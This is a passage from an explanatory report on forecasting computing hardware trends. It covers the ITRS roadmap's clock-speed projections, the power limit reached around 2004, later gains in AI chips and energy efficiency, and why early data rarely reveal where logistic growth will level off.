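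That result is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, red marked an unsolved problem without assigning a probability, and such problems were often solved. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a deputy leader of the roadmap, told Robertson in 2001 that the industry had solved a few of the 1999 problems and that members had postponed some others by a year or more. Leakage through the gate insulator was one of the problems marked red, and manufacturers overcame it with hafnium in 2007, but leakage below the threshold voltage remained. Second, the roadmap's warning was about Moore's law, and transistor counts kept growing. The engineers had the date of the trouble roughly right but didn't say which trend it would stop.

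At least one group forecast a severe slowdown, though on different grounds. In 2000, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin argued that signals on a chip's wires would not keep up with its transistors. They simulated future processors on that basis and projected that performance would grow only about 12% a year, down from more than 50% at the time. DeBenedictis (2010), in *Moore's Law*, a lecture on the roadmap, notes that growth over the following years was nearer 30%, partly because manufacturers used more power than the study assumed. The forecast therefore looked too pessimistic for a while. The National Research Council's later figure of a factor of 2 per decade is about 7% a year, lower than the Austin forecast.

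Nickel also wrote to people in the industry to ask about the 2007 revisions. Had the earlier editions failed to predict the breakdown, or had they simply set aggressive targets until there was no choice but to admit defeat? Most replies dealt with the physics. Dennard, who sent a thoughtful one with several attachments, would not comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts, but wrote that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game", and added that Texas Instruments had quit too early. As Nickel pointed out, the sensible bet depends on the payoffs as well as the odds. A chipmaker that prepares for a shrink that never comes wastes a design, while one that gives up on a shrink its rivals achieve may lose the market. An engineer could think the wall had an even chance of holding and still have good reason to plan as if it wouldn't. (Nickel's project stopped before it was finished,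 and without the 1990s editions of the roadmap, which nobody would sell.)

### Targets or predictions

The roadmap's 20 gigahertz figure can be read as a target as well as a prediction. Allan and colleagues, who helped write the 2001 edition, say it was put together "in the spirit of a challenge", to identify what the industry would need to stay on Moore's law. They also call it the industry's "best current estimate" of its research needs. That edition's executive summary, ITRS (2001), similarly credits the earlier American roadmaps with both an outlook on major trends and clear targets for researchers.

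The way the numbers were produced supports the defence. DeBenedictis examined the spreadsheet behind the 2003 edition, which has a column for each year and more than a hundred rows of transistor properties. Engineers first entered a smooth exponential as the target for transistor speed. They then entered voltages, layer thicknesses and other properties, scheduling inventions for particular years, and adjusted them until the calculated speed matched the target, usually to one decimal place. The power figures were whatever resulted from these choices. Figures produced this way show what would have to go right for the trend to continue, but they are poor evidence that the engineers expected everything to go right.

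The figure of 28.8 gigahertz was flawed even as a target. A target should be achievable if the research succeeds, but the same chapter calculated that chips following the plan would exceed their power limits twentyfold. The later revisions are also hard to explain as pure target-setting, because the 2007 revision lowered the growth rate, as a forecaster would, partly to reflect the slowing already seen in real chips.

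Readers outside the industry tended to ignore the distinction. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, plots frequency from 1976 to 2016. Its source note lists the roadmap's 2002 update as the "data" for 2001 onwards, so most of the last fifteen years of the exponential curve shows planned frequencies, not measured ones.

The defence therefore excuses the engineers more than it excuses people who relied on their numbers. It also makes the 1999 edition's good record less impressive, because companies that coordinate their research around a smooth curve tend to stay on it for as long as they can.

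### Combining a trend with a mechanism

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute that commissioned Nickel, used the clock-frequency case in an argument about how to forecast. Forecasters who take the outside view ignore the details of a process and assume it will behave as similar processes have, or as it has so far. Those who take the inside view rely on a model of how the process works. Muehlhauser thought clock frequency called for an "intensely informed" inside view, because the trend had held for decades and then broke for reasons engineers understood.

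For harder cases, Muehlhauser recommended "model combination and adjustment", in which the forecaster makes several outside-view estimates, weights them by how relevant they seem, and corrects the result using whatever is known about the mechanism. Muehlhauser's example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. A diner can average separate estimates of how good dinner will be, based on reviews, a friend's opinion and the diner's own taste in food. But a diner who has just eaten a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet should adjust that average.

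The 2001 roadmap contained both a trend and a power estimate that could be combined to forecast clock frequency. The trend gave 28.8 gigahertz for 2016. By the roadmap's own estimate, such chips would need 20 times too much power, and removing the whole excess by slowing the clock would have brought them down to 1.4 gigahertz. Ordinary processors in fact ran at around 4 gigahertz, so the trend was too high by a factor of seven and the crude power calculation too low by a factor of nearly three. Their geometric mean, 6.4 gigahertz, was closer than either. This is only an illustration, because equal weights are easy to choose in hindsight and a slower clock does not reduce leakage. Still, the combined forecast would have been far better than the one the industry published, and the industry already had the information to make it.

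Muehlhauser's advice offers little guidance on how to weigh a trend against the mechanism that could end it. In Nickel's account, the experts knew about both but were unsure how long ingenuity could delay the limit, and knowing more device physics would not have settled that.

### The shape of the break

If clock frequency had followed a logistic curve, the slowdown would have shown up years before 2004. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 4 gigahertz that passes through the Intel 4004 in 1971 and the 3-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2002 reaches its inflection point, 2 gigahertz, in mid-1998. Real processors reached 2 gigahertz in 2001. By then, growth on the curve has slowed to a fraction of its original rate, but actual frequency rose by about 50% between 2001 and 2002, faster than its average of 31% a year since 1971.

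A curve fitted to the record up to 2003 would have given almost no warning. The only hint was that the fastest chips gained just 7% between 2002 and 2003, and one slow year is easy to attribute to the timing of product launches. Chips were also still slightly ahead of the roadmap. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter from when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 gigahertz, puts the doubling time for frequency at three years and predicts 10 gigahertz within five years, which continues the existing trend.

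The break looks much more like a kink, and the power formula suggests why. A chip that may use at most $P_{\max}$ watts can run no faster than

$$f_{\max} = \frac{P_{\max}}{C V^2},$$

where $C$ is now the capacitance that the whole chip switches in a cycle. As long as designers want a frequency below this bound, it costs them nothing and leaves no trace in the frequency data. Once they reach it, frequency can rise only as fast as $CV^2$ falls or cooling improves. A logistic brake is on from the start and tightens gradually. This one comes on all at once, and on a logarithmic plot it joins a steep line to a much flatter one. The real corner was a little rounded, because different chips hit the bound at different times and several other limits arrived with it. The Sandia report calls 2004 a "perfect storm" and lists, among others, diminishing returns from more complex cores and the rising cost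 of sending signals off the chip.

A forecaster who plotted power instead of frequency could have foreseen the break. According to the same report, power density rose about a thousandfold between 1975 and 2005, or one doubling every three years. At that pace, misjudging the limit of affordable cooling by a factor of two moves the predicted date by only three years. Supply voltage was another warning sign. Its decline slowed from about 2001, while frequency was still rising as fast as before, yet the 2001 roadmap projected that voltage would fall to 0.4 volts.

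## Which hardware trends continued after 2005

The top clock frequency of processors has doubled only once since 2002, and the chips that train AI models run at lower frequencies than the 3-gigahertz Pentium 4 of that year. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). Yet it performs about a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) additions and multiplications per second. Several other measures of hardware kept improving after clock frequency stalled, at very different rates.

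Single-thread speed, or how fast a chip runs one sequence of instructions, kept growing after 2004, but more slowly. It had grown more than 50% a year before then, and the National Research Council measured and forecast growth of roughly 7% a year afterward.

### Density, memory and the cost of a transistor

Moore's law in the strict sense, that transistor counts double about every two years, held until at least 2021, more than fifteen years after Dennard scaling ended. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, or one per 100-nanometre square.

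Transistor density has grown more slowly since about 2020, when TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, began volume production of its 5-nanometre generation. The 3-nanometre generation was meant to be 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). For the 2-nanometre generation, which entered volume production in late 2025, TSMC reports a little over 1.15 times the density of the 3-nanometre generation for a whole chip. Density therefore roughly doubled, at best, in five years, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it more than fivefold.

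The names of chip generations make features seem to shrink faster than they do. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, pointed out in a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) that going from 28 to 4 nanometres sounds like a sevenfold reduction, but the spacing of the metal wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three.

The cells in SRAM, the on-chip memory that holds data beside the circuits that use it, have stopped shrinking. Intel's cells used to shrink to between 0.5 and 0.6 of their previous size in each generation. In TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, the cell that stores one bit took up 0.021 square micrometres, and WikiChip Fuse found the same figure for the main version of the 3-nanometre generation. TSMC's *Memory* describes a 2-nanometre design from 2025 whose cell is still that size. Engineers increased the density of the memory as a whole by a factor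 of 1.1 by changing the design around the cell.

Memory therefore takes up a growing share of each chip. In WikiChip Fuse's example of a hypothetical chip with 40% of its transistors in memory, the memory covers about 18% of the area at 16 nanometres and nearly 30% at 3 nanometres. Since 2022, AMD has got around this problem by bonding extra memory on top of the processor (Lapedus, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*).

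The cost of a transistor used to fall by 20% to 30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. In 2014 Or-Bach, whose company develops stacked chips and so had an interest in the conclusion, argued that the decline had ended with the 28-nanometre generation. Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion in 2023, finding that the cost had been flat since that generation went into mass production in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

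The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has a slightly more optimistic estimate. It calculates that the 3-nanometre generation raised transistor density by 56% and wafer cost by 35%, so a dollar buys about 15% more transistors. But it calls this the weakest gain from any major generation in more than fifty years. At the old rates, a dollar would have bought 56% to 104% more transistors after two years.

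### Substitutes for a faster clock

Manufacturers first responded to the power limit by putting several cores on one chip. Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, a computer architect, explains in MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013) that holding the clock steady, or even lowering it, keeps power down while the extra transistors go into more cores. If a designer lowers a core's voltage and frequency by 20% each, its power, given by $P = CV^2f$, falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the original. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core and do 1.6 times as much work.

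They do so only if the work can be divided between them. If a fraction $f$ of a program can run in parallel on $N$ cores and the rest has to run in sequence, the program speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/N}.$$

Amdahl's law limits how much extra cores can speed up a program. A program that is 95% parallel runs about 15 times as fast on 64 cores as on one, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast.

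Graphics processors, or GPUs, take the same idea much further, with hundreds or thousands of small, simple cores, because drawing an image means repeating a calculation for millions of pixels. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and that work can be divided among many cores just as well.

Even a simple core spends most of its energy on overhead. By Dally's figures for 45-nanometre circuits, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its data takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the resulting multiplication and addition take 1.5 in total. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units, which multiply two small matrices with a single instruction. Each instruction performs 128 operations, which take 110 picojoules in total, and the overhead is still about 30. Including overhead, the energy per operation falls from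 roughly 16 picojoules to 1.1.

Chip designers also used fewer bits for each number. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts its energy use to about a quarter. Scientific and graphics programs need 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, but neural networks can work with less precise ones, and AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so those values have to be chosen well. Nvidia's format rescales each block of 16 numbers separately and clips rare extreme values. Dally says the clipping alone makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

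Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon so closely that they work as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell generation of 2024 joins two pieces, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, and surrounds them with eight stacks of memory. Keeping memory close matters because moving data takes so much energy. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication and 640 picojoules for reading a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip.

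Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, surveyed 47 AI chips in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The amount of memory on a chip and the speed of reading it each doubled about every four years, while the number of 32-bit operations per second doubled every 2.3 years.

### Where the gains in AI chips came from

Dally has twice divided the growth in Nvidia's peak performance per chip among its sources. Both accounts begin with the Kepler generation of 2012.

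| Source of the gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Matrix units and similar instructions | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Two pieces of silicon | none | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

(The 13 is the factor left over after dividing 5,000 by the other gains.)

These are a manufacturer's figures for peak speed. They start from a chip that Nvidia had not designed for AI, and they count a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. The share that Dally attributes to number formats is also open to dispute, because it rests mainly on the energy of a multiplication, which falls about fourfold each time the length of the numbers in bits is halved. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, uses the rule that halving the length roughly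 doubles a chip's speed. Three halvings would then give a factor of 8 instead of 32, and some other change, such as a higher power budget, would have to explain the remaining factor of 4.

Most of the 5,000-fold gain came from sources that designers can use only once, or only a few more times. Instruction overhead is down to about 11% of the energy, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by only 12%. Number formats went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. Epoch AI concludes that chipmakers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter numbers by 2025. Dally disagrees. He told the Singapore audience that formats can go "quite a bit less than four bits" and that clever coding can bring the average below one. Dally has seen Nvidia's unreleased designs, but he also has an incentive to be optimistic about them.

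The factor of two from skipping zeros applies only when developers set half of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to zero. A larger gain would need networks that still work with fewer nonzero weights. Designers can keep adding silicon, but two pieces cost about twice as much as one and use about twice the power.

Smaller transistors are the only repeatable source of gains in the table that makes each operation more efficient. They contributed a factor of 3 in twelve years, or about 10% a year. If designers found no new ways to improve AI chips, improvement would eventually slow to roughly that rate. They have kept finding new ways for twenty years, so 10% is better treated as a minimum than as a forecast.

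### Operations per second, per dollar and per joule

AI chips have improved steadily at any given number format. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the growth in 16-bit operations per second at 36% a year, with further gains from matrix units and special AI formats. Epoch AI finds that raw machine-learning performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. That is a doubling every eighteen months, or a factor of about 110 per decade, almost exactly the rate at which single processors improved before 2004.

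Buyers have paid for part of this through much higher chip prices. Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022. Even so, operations per dollar have doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. That growth looks faster lately. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from November 2026, puts it at 49% a year since 2023, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

That estimate comes from twelve quarters of sales, to the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers, so the improvement doesn't come from shorter number formats. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long is counted as no better. Almost all of the improvement came from one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. Because the data cover so few quarters,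 the 90% interval is wide, from 36% to 66% a year. A longer comparison gives some support to the central figure. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which also works out to 49% a year.

Energy efficiency began to improve more slowly at about the time Dennard scaling ended. Koomey's law is the observation that the number of operations a computer performs per joule grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and 2.7 years since, so the gain per decade fell from a factor of about 100 to about 13. Supply voltage explains much of the slowdown. It was 1 to 1.2 volts in 2004 and has fallen only to around 0.7 in the two decades since, which cut the energy of each switch by a factor of only about 2.5.

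The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved somewhat faster than that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a doubling about every two years. The group's 2026 overview also gives 40%, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. In the overview's example, the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much work per watt as the A100 of 2020. That is an improvement of 32% a year, between the other two rates.

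Axios reports that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times the performance per watt of the previous generation. Improvement of 40% a year would bring a factor of about 2 in the two years between the two generations. The 50-fold figure is a best case for a redesigned system, and a forecaster who extrapolated it as a chip trend would greatly overestimate future gains.

### The dark silicon forecast

In 2011, some researchers expected that adding cores would soon stop improving performance. If transistors shrink faster than their power use falls, a chip with a fixed power budget can't run all of them at once. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem et al., 2011) estimated how much of a chip would have to stay switched off, and called that part dark silicon.

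"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" combined three models. The first projected how transistors would scale, using either the ITRS industry roadmap or a more cautious forecast. The second used data on real processors to estimate the power and area a core needs for a given speed. The third predicted how fast twelve parallel test programs would run on many cores. The paper limited the cores to a total of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, then added cores until either limit was reached or the programs stopped getting faster.

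Based on the roadmap's figures, 21% of the chip would be dark at the 22-nanometre generation and more than half at the 8-nanometre generation, projected for 2024. By then, the programs would run 7.9 times as fast on average, compared with 32 times if their speed had doubled each generation. Under the cautious forecast, they would run only 3.7 times as fast.

AI chips escaped this limit, partly by using more power. The H100 uses 700 watts, and Epoch AI puts a typical AI chip at around 1,000. But the H100 is also over seven times as large as the area in the study, so it uses about 0.9 watts per square millimetre, compared with 1.1 in the study (a rough comparison, because the study counted only the cores). Manufacturers spread the work over a bigger chip with a much slower clock than the nearly 12 gigahertz implied by the roadmap's figures. In the same year as the study, Bin Sohail, Thottethodi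 and Vijaykumar (2011) argued in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that chips need not leave part of their area unpowered.

Leakage was also lower than expected. In the early 2000s the ITRS predicted that it would dominate processor power use by the end of the decade. In the 2010s manufacturers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can control it from several sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older type would leak 520 watts, while the same number of FinFETs would leak about 0.01 watts.

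Performance gains depended on the kind of work as much as on power. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that eight of their twelve programs would gain no more than tenfold even with practically unlimited power, because too little of the work could run in parallel. For ray tracing, a graphics task, the best design for the 8-nanometre generation had 4,864 cores and left only 8% of the chip dark. The 2011 model's forecast was wrong for AI because training a neural network is much more like ray tracing, an exception already in the model, than like the average test program.

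Much of an AI chip may still be idle at any moment. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Some of the remaining transistors handle control, and some serve other number formats. Designers accept these idle circuits for flexibility, so they are not evidence that power limits forced part of the chip to stay off.

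### The floor under energy per operation

For present transistor technology, Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy that an operation could take. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

$$E = Q N_T + C_L L N V^2.$$

Here $Q$ is the energy lost when one transistor switches, $N_T$ the number of transistors that switch per operation, $C_L$ the capacitance per metre of wire, $L$ the average wire length, $N$ the number of wires charged and $V$ the supply voltage. Each quantity has a range of possible values. For example, a 4-bit operation might switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and the voltage might be between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Repeatedly drawing random values from these ranges gives a central estimate of $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule.

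The H100 performs about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ 16-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit for 16 bits is $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per joule. This is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings away. From the H100's release in 2022, efficiency would reach the limit in about 2038 if it grew 40% a year, or in 2043 if it doubled every 2.7 years. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation), but this moves the dates by only five or six years.

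One of Nvidia's test chips is already closer, at about a fiftieth of the limit. Dally's 2023 slides describe a circuit of 0.15 square millimetres that performs 96 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. It reached that efficiency at only 0.46 volts, on matrices that were half zeros. Its clock runs from 152 megahertz to 1.76 gigahertz depending on the voltage, so the most efficient setting is also slow. A large chip would use extra energy to move data.

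Landauer's principle sets a much lower floor. Erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$kT \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin this is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Suppose that a 4-bit operation erases 30 bits, one for each transistor in the leanest design that Ho and colleagues consider. The floor would then allow $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule. That is about 2,500 times beyond the estimated limit for present technology and about 500,000 times beyond the H100, or 19 doublings.

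Transistors can't approach Landauer's limit because random heat would keep flipping their bits. Switching reliably takes ten to a hundred times more energy than the limit, and the wires use additional energy. Reversible circuits, which recover energy instead of turning it into heat, could in principle go below both Landauer's limit and the higher limit for reliable transistors. Ho and colleagues leave them out because they would need a very different kind of chip.

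Operations could keep getting cheaper for a while after chips reached a limit on energy efficiency. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. With no gain in efficiency, chips would have to become ten times cheaper before the electricity cost as much as the hardware.

### Parallel work and sequential work

After Dennard scaling ended, operations per dollar and per joule kept doubling, and since 2015 the best AI chips have improved as fast as single processors did in the 1990s. Someone who concluded in 2005 that computers had stopped improving would have failed to predict a thousandfold gain in the hardware that mattered most for AI.

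One could equally say that progress continued only for work that can be done in parallel. A program that has to run step by step gained about as much speed in the decade after 2004 as it used to gain in eighteen months. Judging the whole period by AI chips also introduces a selection effect. Dally notes that the algorithms behind modern neural networks date from the 1980s and that they lacked computing power. They succeeded once cheap parallel hardware arrived, while methods that needed faster sequential hardware got no such help.

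The record of parallel hardware is the relevant one for predicting how much computation AI developers can use in training, because developers already divide a single training run among thousands of chips. Answering is harder to divide, because a language model produces its answer piece by piece and each piece depends on the ones before it. Dally says this puts great pressure on memory speed and on the delay within each chip, and memory speed has been doubling only about every four years. Running models that reason at length before answering depends more on these slower trends than training does.

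## Why early data say little about where growth will level off

Operations per dollar on AI chips have doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, with no sign yet of levelling off. A forecaster who has no theory of what will stop such a trend can rarely find the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to early data, even though the growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the very start. Sandberg and colleagues explain that such forecasts tend to be poor unless the data already run from before the inflection point to after it, and by then less than one doubling remains to be forecast.

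### The size of the early signal

On a logistic curve, the relative growth rate is lower than the exponential rate $k$ by the fraction $y/L$, the share of the ceiling already reached, and that share is tiny early on.

Take a quantity that starts at 1, has a ceiling of 1,000 and at first doubles once a year. Its value after $t$ years is

$$y(t) = \frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 2^{-t}}.$$

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic is lower by |
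|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 6% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential is almost equal to the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. In year 8, for example, the logistic curve is at 20% of its ceiling and 20% below the exponential.

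Suppose each reading is typically off by 10%. The error is larger than the gap through year 6, about equal to it in year 7, and half of it in year 8. By year 8, two years before the inflection point, a forecaster who knew that the quantity had started out doubling exactly once a year could be fairly confident that it was slowing.

But forecasters have to estimate the initial growth rate from the same readings, and a slightly lower rate hides the slowing. An exponential that starts 4% higher and doubles every 378 days instead of every 365 passes within 8% of all nine yearly readings up to year 8. With 10% noise in the readings, this curve appears to fit, but it predicts about 3,200 for year 12, four times the true value.

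More measurements help if their errors are independent. Averaging about 45 readings in year 5 would cut the typical error to 1.5%, enough for someone who already knew the growth rate to detect the 3% gap. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the readings share. If a measuring method gives values 3% too high at large values, repeating the measurement will never reveal the gap.

### Exact data and noisy data

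A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three exact readings determine it. If they are equally spaced in time, and $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ stand for one divided by each reading, the ceiling follows from

$$\frac{1}{L} = \frac{u_1 u_3 - u_2^2}{u_1 + u_3 - 2u_2}.$$

Without measurement error, the values for years 3, 4 and 5 in the example are about 7.94, 15.76 and 31.04, and the formula gives a ceiling of 1,000. If the last reading is 1% too low, the formula gives a ceiling of 437. If it is 1% too high, the result is negative, which would mean growth is faster than exponential and has no ceiling.

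A parameter is identifiable if data can determine its value. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural identifiability, which is whether perfect data would determine the parameter, from practical identifiability, which is how well the available data determine it. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, as the formula shows, but it is not practically identifiable from early data with ordinary noise.

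Early readings barely depend on the ceiling, $L$. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a logistic curve is sensitive to the growth rate, $k$, early on and to $L$ later. The sensitivities in the example, with the starting value held at 1, are as follows.

| Year | Effect on the reading of a 1% higher $k$ | Effect of a 1% higher $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
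| 15 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

In year 5, the reading is more than a hundred times as sensitive to the growth rate as to the ceiling. Doubling the ceiling to 2,000 would raise the reading by only 1.5%.

The ceiling can also trade off against the date of the inflection point. While $y$ is far below $L$, the logistic formula is very nearly

$$y(t) \approx L\,e^{-kt_0}\,e^{kt},$$

where $t_0$ is the time of the inflection point. Early data therefore pin down the product $L\,e^{-kt_0}$ but not its two factors. A ceiling of 1,000 with an inflection point in year 10 gives nearly the same early curve as a ceiling of 2,000 with an inflection point in year 11, or a million in year 20.

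Karami and colleagues measured the effect in simulated epidemics. One of their models was a slightly generalised logistic curve for the total number of cases, with a final size of 20,000. They added random noise, fitted the model to the first 20 time units of data, then the first 30 and so on up to 90, and estimated how uncertain each parameter was by refitting the model to 300 artificial data sets. They repeated the procedure 500 times. The final size was the least well determined of the three parameters, and data from before the peak in new cases (the inflection point of the total) gave little information about it. In the noisier simulations, the uncertainty about the final size sometimes grew as the epidemic began to slow, and fell sharply only once the data extended past the peak.

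The same simulations are a reason to distrust narrow error bars. For some of the epidemic models, short and noisy stretches of data produced fairly narrow confidence intervals that missed the true value. A confidence interval describes how much the estimate would move if the noise were different, so it can be narrow even when the estimate is biased.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) compares logistic fits to readings from different parts of the curve. Early-to-middle readings determined the growth rate and starting value well, and better than the same number of readings spread over the whole curve, but they left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. Middle-to-late readings had the opposite weakness, failing to determine the growth rate and starting value.

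Early data do set a lower limit on where growth will level off. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* tested this with 22 simulated measurements of a growing ball of cells over five days. The measurements could show only that the maximum size was greater than the sizes already observed.

The lower limit on the ceiling can be somewhat higher than that if the growth rate is known. Suppose the year-5 reading is 32, as exponential growth would predict, with a typical error of 10%. A ceiling of 124 would have produced a value of 26, two typical errors lower, so anything below 124 is unlikely. A ceiling of 300 would have produced 29 and a ceiling of a million 32, and one reading is too imprecise to distinguish them. The ceiling is therefore probably at least about four times the current level, which leaves room for one more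 doubling before the inflection point and perhaps many more.

### When the form of the brake is unknown

So far the forecaster has at least known that the curve is logistic. Stuart Armstrong, one of Sandberg's co-authors, argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that uncertainty about the form of the curve is the deeper problem. A more general S-curve obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left[1 - g\!\left(\frac{y}{L}\right)\right]y,$$

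where $g$ is a damping function, or brake, that is close to 0 while the quantity is small and reaches 1 at the ceiling. The logistic curve is the special case in which $g$ equals $y/L$.

In an epidemic, that special case follows from assuming that everyone has the same number of friends, drawn at random from the whole population, and meets them equally often. Once half the population has been infected, half of an infected person's meetings are with people who can no longer catch the disease, so the growth rate is half what it was at the start. In reality, a person's friends tend to know each other and people change their habits during an epidemic, and each departure from the assumption gives a different $g$.

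Armstrong drew several growth curves that started with the same value and slope but slowed in different ways. They included one that at first slowed less than a logistic curve, one that at first slowed more, and one that didn't slow at first but then did so suddenly. The curves stayed close together near the start but later diverged, with very different inflection points and ceilings.

More precise measurement may not help. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that are identical up to half the ceiling and diverge only above that point, so no one could tell them apart even with perfect data from the lower half. Such a curve is easy to make from the example. The quantity follows the logistic path to 500, just before year 10, and from then on its proportional growth rate stays at half the original rate instead of falling further. It then doubles every two years with no ceiling.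 By year 20 it has passed 16,000, while the ordinary logistic curve has reached 999.

The growth of clock frequency slowed late, when designers reached the limit on power. Armstrong gives the spread of a new technology as another example. Marketing theory divides buyers into groups, from innovators and early adopters to laggards. Early sales come entirely from the first two groups, so if the later groups decide differently, early sales figures can't be used to predict how many of them will buy.

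A common response is to fit many kinds of curve and choose the one that fits best. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models that researchers had recommended for the purpose and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They then used simulated data to test methods of selecting a model by its fit and stability. They found it easier to identify a class of possible models than to find the best one.

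The example shows that a curve can fit early data closely and still give a badly wrong ceiling. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls by the same amount with every doubling. One such curve passes within 2% of all eight readings from year 0 to year 7, a difference that noise of any practical size would hide. Its ceiling is $2^{85}$, or about $4 \times 10^{25}$, while the true ceiling is 1,000. The two curves nearly match in those years because growth has hardly begun to slow. By year 15, the Gompertz curve gives about 16,000 and the true curve gives 970.

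To address this problem, Meade and Islam combined the forecasts of several models, and the combined forecast tended to do better than the individual ones. This helps guard against choosing the wrong model within a class. It helps less when every model has been fitted to the same uninformative stretch of data, because averaging ceilings of 1,000 and $10^{25}$ gives a result that depends entirely on the averaging method.

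### What the fitting software returns

Curve-fitting software will usually return a ceiling even when the data don't show one, and the errors are systematic. In simulations by Sandberg and colleagues, the fitted inflection point tended to fall near the date where the data stopped, and early estimates of the ceiling drifted towards twice the current level. These are the same error, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. A fit that places the inflection point near the present is therefore weak evidence that growth is slowing.

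Theodore Modis, a physicist by training who defends S-curves and estimates that he has fitted 15,000 to 20,000 of them to historical data, reports the same bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He writes that every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years.

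Some attempts to fit a logistic curve to data fail. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, the test data come from a known logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. The plan was to fit a curve to 16 noisy readings, repeat this a thousand times, and report the range of estimated ceilings.

| Readings taken between times | Share of the ceiling at the end | Estimated ceiling (true value 1) |
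|---|---|---|
| −5 and −2 | 12% | no answer |
| −5 and 0 | 50% | no answer |
| −5 and 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| −5 and 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

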